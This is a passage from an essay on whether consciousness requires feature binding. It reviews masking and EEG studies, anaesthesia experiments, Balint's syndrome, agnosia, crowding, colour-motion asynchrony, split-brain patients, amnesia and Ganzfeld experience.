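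The revision is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. A supporter can explain a failure of unconscious integration over a short distance by saying that the task was too complex, and a success over a long distance by saying that the task was simple. Few studies have varied one kind of distance while keeping the others constant. Hirschhorn and colleagues also accepted each study's interpretation of its own results and didn't assess the statistics, so their conclusion that unconscious integration occurs over small windows is only as reliable as those studies.

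### The camera and the tripod

Palgi, Bester-Arest and colleagues (2025) tested unconscious integration more carefully in five experiments, reported in *Object relations are processed with, but not without, awareness*. They briefly showed people pairs of pictures, some related, such as a camera and a tripod, and others unrelated, such as fireworks and chewing gum. People then had to say whether the objects in a second, clearly visible pair were related.

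When people could see the first pair, they answered in an average of 1,419 milliseconds if both pairs were related or both unrelated, and in 1,583 milliseconds if only one was related. When masks hid the first pair, the averages were 1,415 and 1,414 milliseconds. The results from the 25 people who did the hidden version were about 34 times as likely if the hidden pairs had no effect as if they had an effect.

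Palgi and colleagues then measured the brain's electrical activity. When people see an object or word that doesn't fit with another, a signal called the N400 becomes stronger about 400 milliseconds later. In 45 people, the N400 was practically the same for related and unrelated hidden pairs. It clearly differed in 12 others, who were shown the same pictures for the same 30 milliseconds but could see them because the mask came 200 milliseconds after the pictures disappeared instead of 10. So 30 milliseconds is long enough for the brain to relate two objects, at least if no mask follows immediately.

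The checks for awareness were also better than in many earlier studies. People rated how clearly they had seen each pair, and the main analysis of hidden pairs mostly used those they said they hadn't seen at all. In a separate test, they said whether the pictures were upright or upside down, which they could have done after glimpsing only one. Two of the experiments on brain activity included people who were hardly better than guessing at either task, and one used 200 questions for the orientation test. In the experiment with 45 people, there was strong statistical evidence that they did slightly better than guessing when judging whether hidden pairs were related. This may have been faint awareness, but it wasn't enough to produce a difference in the N400.

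The main weakness is that Palgi and colleagues didn't show that the brain had recognised the hidden pictures. If it hadn't recognised the camera or the tripod, it had nothing to relate. *Make the Unconscious Explicit to Boost the Science of Consciousness* recommends including a simpler task that people can do unconsciously with the same stimuli. If participants succeeded at that task and failed at the harder one, the failure would be much stronger evidence of a limit on unconscious integration. The pictures were also new to the participants and covered about 7 degrees of the visual field, so the brain may still be able to integrate familiar or closely spaced objects unconsciously.

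Palgi and colleagues conclude that consciousness probably has an important role in relating objects to one another. If so, relating objects may depend on consciousness more than simple feature binding does. But even if the brain can relate new objects only when a person is conscious of them, it doesn't follow that relating them produces the consciousness, because being conscious of the objects might be what allows the brain to relate them.

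### Binding signals under anaesthesia

Anaesthesia tests this differently, by removing consciousness in general instead of hiding one picture. Crick and Koch acknowledged that most of the experiments behind their theory had used lightly anaesthetised cats, and that nobody knew whether the cats were aware of anything. Alert cats had similar rhythms, so the anaesthetic wasn't producing them. But if the anaesthetised cats were unconscious, the synchrony in their visual cortex was not sufficient for consciousness.

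Crick and Koch also cited a study that supported their view. When a person hears a click, the brain briefly produces a rhythm of about 40 cycles a second, and the study reported that this rhythm disappears when an anaesthetic makes the person unconscious. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, since rhythms in different brain areas could respond differently to anaesthetics.

Jones (2016) reports in *Neuroelectrical Approaches To Binding Problems* that Koch himself was later among those who pointed out that synchrony occurs without consciousness during anaesthesia and seizures. Jones suggests that excessive synchrony may disrupt binding, because it prevents the feedback the brain needs to group features. A defender of Crick and Koch could therefore say that synchrony binds features only when it is limited to those of one object. This reply works for a seizure, in which huge numbers of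 neurons fire together, but not for the cats, whose synchrony depended on whether the neurons were responding to one bar or two.

In 1998, Victor Lamme, Karl Zipser and Henk Spekreijse recorded from the primary visual cortex (V1) of monkeys looking at a figure on a background, both patterned with lines. When the monkeys were awake, neurons fired faster in response to the figure than to an identical patch of the background. Under anaesthesia, this difference disappeared, but the neurons still responded normally to the orientation of the lines.

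This finding supports Roelfsema's proposal better than the cat experiments support Crick and Koch's. Neurons still responded to simple features after consciousness was lost, but the extra firing that separates a figure from its background disappeared. However, anaesthesia also makes the whole cortex respond in a simpler way to a magnetic pulse, so the loss of the figure signal may be only one effect of a much wider breakdown in communication. The signal and consciousness disappeared together, but the recordings don't show whether losing one caused the loss of the other.

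## Can there be conscious experience without binding?

If consciousness depended on binding, people whose binding fails should lose experience as well as accuracy. Someone who can't tell which of two letters is red should see less than other people, or perhaps nothing. Brain damage, peripheral vision and split-brain surgery provide some evidence about whether this happens. They also help distinguish the binding of features into objects from phenomenal unity, in which someone has several experiences together as parts of one.

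### A colour that floats off to one side

R.M., the patient who put colours on the wrong letters, had a stroke in 1991, at age 54, and another several months later. *The Role of Neural Mechanisms of Attention in Solving the Binding Problem* (Reynolds and Desimone, 1999) reports that the strokes damaged large parts of the parietal and occipital lobes on both sides but spared the temporal and frontal lobes. He developed Balint's syndrome, so he could see only about one object at a time and had great difficulty locating or reaching for it.

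In a study reported in 1995, Stacia Friedman-Hill, Lynn Robertson and Anne Treisman showed the patient R.M. two letters in different colours. After looking at a red X and a yellow O, he might say that he saw a yellow X. He made such errors on 23 percent of trials despite having up to ten seconds to look, and *The Interaction of Spatial and Object Pathways* (1997) adds that he did so even when looking directly at one of the letters.

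A person who saw both colours but didn't know how they were paired would choose the wrong one half the time. If R.M. guessed whenever he lacked the pairing, he lacked it on about 46 percent of trials. His binding was therefore badly damaged but not absent.

It is hard to tell whether he saw loose features or whole objects with the wrong colours. "Yellow X" sounds like a description of an ordinary object, and a test of G.K., another patient with damage to both parietal lobes, also suggests whole objects. With short exposures, G.K. made false pairings that he was certain were correct, which suggests that they looked like real objects to him. With longer exposures, he made more false pairings that he was unsure about, some of which may have been guesses.

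UC Davis' *Patient Reveals Clues to How Brain 'Binds' Images Together* also quotes R.M. as saying "it keeps shifting colors" and "the color is floating off to one side". The first remark could describe an object whose features keep recombining. The second is hard to read as a description of any object, whether its features are bound correctly or incorrectly, because the colour seems to have separated from the letter.

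This matters for feature integration theory, the idea that attention to a place joins the features there. Treccani (2018), in *The Neuropsychology of Feature Binding and Conscious Perception*, explains that in the theory's original form, the brain can process unbound features but only bound ones can become conscious. R.M.'s yellow X is consistent with this, since its features were bound, though wrongly. A floating colour is harder to reconcile with the theory, though a defender could say that the colour was still attached to a place and was therefore a small coloured object of its own.

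R.M. was very bad at locating things, however. Asked whether a target was at the centre or to one side of it, with three possible answers, he was right about 70 percent of the time. Asked whether an X was to the left or right of an O, or above or below it, he was right about half the time, no better than guessing. The philosopher John Schwenkler concluded in 2012 that R.M. saw shapes that didn't appear to be in space at all.

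Chomanski, in *Visual Spatial Awareness Probably Requires Visual Awareness of Space*, thinks the places were only indefinite. A listener with closed eyes may be unable to say which of two speakers is on the right, but the voices still seem to come from somewhere. R.M. also complained that stationary letters drifted about the screen, and it is hard to see how a letter could seem to drift without seeming to be anywhere. In later tests he could usually say whether a light was to the left, to the right or straight ahead, though he often misjudged its distance. Chomanski acknowledges that R.M. may have improved by then, but his reading accounts for both the early and the later results. On this reading, the features R.M. saw were at least vaguely tied to places.

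R.M.'s brain may also have bound more than he could report. *A world unglued* describes an experiment by Ewa Wojciulik and Nancy Kanwisher in which he saw one coloured word and one white word and had to report the coloured one. He did poorly, yet his reaction times in another task depended on which word was coloured, so some part of his visual system had paired the colour with the correct word. If so, his damage kept correct bindings from reaching awareness, and his case doesn't show what experience is like when the brain fails to bind.

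### Does binding to a place bring things into awareness?

Treccani thinks the binding that matters for consciousness joins an object's features to its location. She and her colleagues tested a patient with unilateral neglect, a condition in which people fail to notice things on one side after damage to the opposite side of the brain. The patient responded to the colour of a central target while another coloured item appeared beside it. When this item appeared on the neglected side, the patient was unaware of it, but both its colour and its position affected reaction times.

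On the side the patient could attend to, the effect of the item's colour depended on its position. Earlier studies had found this dependence only when people perceived the two features as belonging to one object. On the neglected side, where the patient saw nothing, the effects of colour and position added together. The patient's brain had apparently registered both features without joining them.

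This is what we would expect if awareness required features to be bound to places. But the evidence comes from one patient, and a failure of attention could have prevented both the binding and the awareness without either depending on the other. Treccani says only that binding features to places might be necessary for awareness. She also accepts that people with neglect, Balint's syndrome or damage to the primary visual cortex can bind lines into shapes they aren't aware of, so that kind of binding isn't sufficient for awareness.

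Grouping can also change what a person with Balint's syndrome notices. Association for Psychological Science's *Mind in a Bind* reports that Treisman described a patient who could not detect both colours in a display until lines joined pairs of differently coloured elements. The patient then treated each pair as one thing. Joining the elements brought more into awareness, although the lines may have worked by spreading attention from one element to the next.

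None of these patients clearly shows a loss of phenomenal unity. When R.M. said that a colour was floating to one side, he was reporting the colour and the letter together, so there was presumably something it was like to see both. The things people with Balint's syndrome miss seem to be absent from their experience, and nothing suggests that they are present in a second, separate experience. Robertson described R.M.'s visual world as chaotic, but a chaotic experience can still be unified.

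### Parts that don't add up

People with visual agnosia have difficulty recognising things by sight even though their eyes and basic vision work well enough. Those with the apperceptive form see colours, textures and brightness but, according to Revonsuo, don't seem to see solid forms or surfaces. They move around so badly that others may think they are blind. They sometimes infer what a thing is from its colour or texture, without seeing its shape. Revonsuo concludes that they do have visual experience, but that it is peculiarly structureless.

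Other patients see the parts but not the whole. One man with prosopagnosia, an inability to recognise faces, said he could see eyes, nose and mouth quite clearly, "but they just don't add up". Course material from the online education company Alison describes someone who saw a photographed paintbrush as a wooden stick and a separate black object, the bristles.

These cases are strong evidence that people can be conscious without binding parts into whole objects. The man who saw a nose and a mouth had a less structured experience than other people have, but he plainly had an experience, and his reports fit what we would expect from his damaged vision. The cases don't rule out that consciousness needs simpler binding. A nose combines many edges and shades, and even a structureless patch of brown combines a colour with a location in the visual field.

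Something similar, though much milder, happens to everyone. A person whose eyes are fixed on one word of a printed page can see that there are letters a few words away but usually can't read them. Poor sharpness is only part of the reason, because a letter that is easy to read on its own in the same place becomes unreadable when other letters are close to it. This effect is called crowding. In 1970, Herman Bouma found that neighbours interfere with a letter if they are closer to it than about half its distance from the point where the eyes are looking. A letter 10 degrees from that point needs about 5 degrees of clear space.

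The features of crowded objects seem to survive in some form. In 2001, Laura Parkes and colleagues showed people a cluster of small striped patches away from the centre of gaze. They couldn't report the tilt of an individual patch, but they could estimate the average tilt of the group. Their brains had evidently used the individual tilts but lost track of which patch had which.

One explanation of crowding is that the visual system combines features over too large an area. What people see at the edge of vision would then be a badly bound mixture, like R.M.'s yellow X spread over several letters. Crowding does show that people can experience a lot of detail that they can't assign to objects. It is also a good example of unity without accurate feature binding, since the jumbled letters at the side and the clear word in the middle are parts of the same view.

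### Is colour seen before motion?

Healthy people also mispair features in time. In 1997, Konstantinos Moutoussis and Semir Zeki showed people a checkerboard pattern that kept reversing direction and changing colour, and asked which colour went with which direction. They varied the delay between the colour changes and the direction changes. People's pairings were systematically shifted, as they would be if they saw the colour first. According to Zeki's *A massively asynchronous, parallel brain* (2015), people perceive colour about 40 milliseconds before orientation and about 80 milliseconds before motion.

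Suppose a pattern switches from moving down to moving up at the same instant it changes from green to red. If people become aware of colour 80 milliseconds sooner than of direction, the pattern will briefly look red while still seeming to move down, a combination that was never on the screen. To make the two changes look simultaneous, the experimenter would have to reverse the direction 80 milliseconds before changing the colour.

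Zeki infers that the brain has no clock that delays the fast processes until the slow ones finish. This fits his theory of separate "micro-consciousnesses", which would then occur at slightly different times. He suggests that the brain joins them after perception, outside the visual areas. If he is right, feature binding isn't necessary for consciousness, because the features are conscious before the brain binds them.

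Several findings suggest that processing time matters. When people pair up-and-down motion with left-and-right motion, they show no delay between the two. They perceive changes of direction sooner when the angle between the alternating directions is smaller, and Derek Arnold and Colin Clifford showed that altering this angle changes the time gap between colour and motion. Zeki's explanation is that neurons in area V5 suppress responses to the opposite direction, which slows those responses.

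However, experiments on pairing measure when people judge things to have happened, which may differ from when they experienced them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the psychologist Marcel Kinsbourne argued in 1992 that the brain can represent when an event happened without relying on when it finishes processing that event, just as a letter about Monday can arrive after one about Wednesday. The brain could therefore assign the wrong times to a colour and a movement that became conscious together.

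The results also depend on the task. Zeki notes that when people judge which change came first, some experimenters still find that colour leads, while others find no gap. In 2002, Shin'ya Nishida and Alan Johnston reported that the mispairing occurred when the changes were rapid but largely disappeared when they were slower. They proposed that people match salient moments in the two sequences and sometimes match the wrong ones. A fixed delay before motion reaches awareness should appear at both speeds. Zeki replies that if the gap depends on the task, different tasks must take different times, so the brain's mechanisms are still not synchronised. That may well be true, but a lack of synchrony between mechanisms doesn't imply separate experiences.

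Even a real gap of 80 milliseconds would not break phenomenal unity. During the moment when the pattern looks red and still seems to move down, the person sees both at once and can report them as a pair, which the experiment relies on. The experiment gives some evidence of temporary misbinding but very little evidence that colour and motion belong to different streams of consciousness.

Stronger evidence for Zeki's view comes from people who have lost the primary visual cortex on one side. Some of them say they are aware of fast movement in the blind half of the visual field but see no shape or colour there, a condition called Riddoch syndrome. This suggests that someone can be conscious of motion without binding it to other features of an object. But the motion still has a direction and a rough position, and the rest of the person's brain is working and producing the report, so the condition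 doesn't isolate a micro-consciousness.

### One subject or two?

Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Each hemisphere receives signals from the opposite half of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech. After the operation, experimenters can therefore show something to one hemisphere and test what the other can do with it.

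Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues did this from the 1960s onwards. If "key" appeared on the left of a screen and "ring" on the right, a patient would say the word was "ring", but the patient's left hand, feeling among hidden objects, would pick out a key. In another test, the right hemisphere of a patient called P.S. saw a snowy scene while his left hemisphere saw a chicken's claw. His left hand chose a picture of a shovel and his right hand chose a picture of a chicken. He explained aloud that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

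Sperry thought that split-brain surgery left patients with two separate streams of consciousness. Each hemisphere could recognise a word or an object, so feature binding worked normally on both sides, but patients couldn't combine what the two sides had seen. If Sperry was right, one brain can have two well-bound visual scenes without any experience that includes both, so binding within a scene doesn't guarantee that everything the brain is conscious of is unified.

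Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged this view in 2017. They tested two patients with a divided corpus callosum, showing them things in either half of the visual field and having them answer aloud, with the left hand or with the right. The patients knew when something was there, wherever it appeared, and did much better than chance at reporting its location, tilt and identity. How they answered made no difference, even when they were highly confident. On the classic account, they should have been unable to say what appeared on the left or to respond to it with the right hand.

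They still couldn't compare things across the middle of the screen. When shown one shape on the left and another on the right, they could respond to each but couldn't tell whether the two were the same. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation had split perception but left a single conscious person who received two unconnected streams of visual information.

Gazzaniga and others replied that the hemispheres might be cooperating by other routes. Some pathways below the cortex remain after the surgery, each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side, and over the years a patient may learn to pass hints from one side to the other through small movements of the eyes or body. Pinto's supporters can object that if the hemispheres could signal freely, patients should also have been able to compare the two sides. Critics can answer that a hint that something is present needs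 only one bit of information, while a comparison may need more than small movements can carry. Results from only two patients are unlikely to settle the dispute on their own.

The number of subjects is harder still to determine. Both sides agree that some information crosses between the hemispheres and some doesn't, but we can't infer directly from either fact what it is like to be the patient. Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that there may be no whole number of minds in such cases. Tim Bayne has suggested that one stream of consciousness might switch between the hemispheres, so that experience is unified at each moment even though its content comes alternately from each side. On that view, P.S. would not have been conscious of the claw and the snow at the same time.

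Which view is right matters less for the relation between binding and unity. If there are two subjects, phenomenal unity has broken down, but features are still properly bound. If there is one, a single experience can include two shapes that the person cannot relate to each other. Bayne and Chalmers would call the second case a failure of access unity, since the patient can use each shape but not both together.

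### Scenes that leave no trace

Damage to the hippocampus interferes with a different kind of binding. In 1953, a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison formed almost no new memories of events for the rest of his life. He could still hold a conversation, describe what was in front of him and repeat a short list of digits. Nobody who worked with him seems to have doubted that he was conscious.

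The musician Clive Wearing lost most of his ability to remember after an infection in 1985. He filled diaries with claims that he had just become conscious for the first time, often crossing out the previous entry. He was wrong that he had not been conscious before, but he was clearly conscious as he wrote each entry. So a person can be conscious without forming a lasting binding of a moment's contents into an event they can later recall.

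Amnesia can also impair binding over short delays and in imagined scenes. In 2006, Ingrid Olson and colleagues found that amnesic patients could remember objects or locations for eight seconds but had trouble remembering which object had been in which location. Other researchers have argued that such tasks already draw on long-term memory. In 2007, Demis Hassabis, Eleanor Maguire and their colleagues asked five patients with hippocampal damage to imagine scenes such as lying on a sandy beach. Most described isolated fragments that didn't fit together in one space. Other patients with similar damage have since done well at this, so it is uncertain how much the hippocampus contributes.

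If Hassabis and colleagues were right, their patients had a deficit like agnosia, but in imagination rather than perception. When they thought of a beach, they had something in mind, but its parts were poorly joined. Neither they nor Molaison showed any sign that the sights, sounds and feelings of a given moment had separated into different experiences.

### A field of plain light

All these people still had some binding, so it would be useful to find an experience that needs none. A promising candidate is the experience of seeing a *Ganzfeld* (German for "whole field"), an evenly lit, featureless field of view that psychologists often create by placing halved table-tennis balls over people's eyes. People typically see a fog of uniform colour with no objects, edges or definite distance.

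If binding means working out which of several features belong together, it isn't necessary for every experience. A person who sees only fog is conscious, but with one colour and nothing else in view, there are no features to pair, so a list of features leaves no uncertainty about the scene. Binding may still be necessary for any experience of several distinct things.

Someone who believes that binding is always necessary has two replies. First, the fog fills the visual field, and perhaps the brain must relate the different parts of the field to form one expanse. Second, the person is also aware of other things, such as the pressure of the chair, a faint hum and some boredom. Even if the fog needs no feature binding, the person experiences it together with these other things.

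These are difficult to strip away. After several minutes in a *Ganzfeld*, the colour tends to fade to grey, and some people report periods when they seem not to be seeing at all. Visual experience might need some contrast to continue, but it might equally be that cells in the eye and brain stop responding to an unchanging signal, which would have little to do with binding. Some experienced meditators report states of awareness with no objects, thoughts or sense of space. Taken at face value, such a state would be unified only trivially, because it would have no separate contents to bind. But meditators can describe it only afterwards, and the experience may have had details they don't remember.

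A simple experience also need not have a simple cause. Seeing plain light, like seeing darkness in Tononi's photodiode example, rules out every other scene the person could have seen, which requires a brain that can tell those scenes apart. The person in the *Ganzfeld* has nothing to bind at that moment, but their brain will bind the features of a red cup and a blue book as soon as the table-tennis balls come off. No experiment on people can show whether a system that could never bind features might still see the light.
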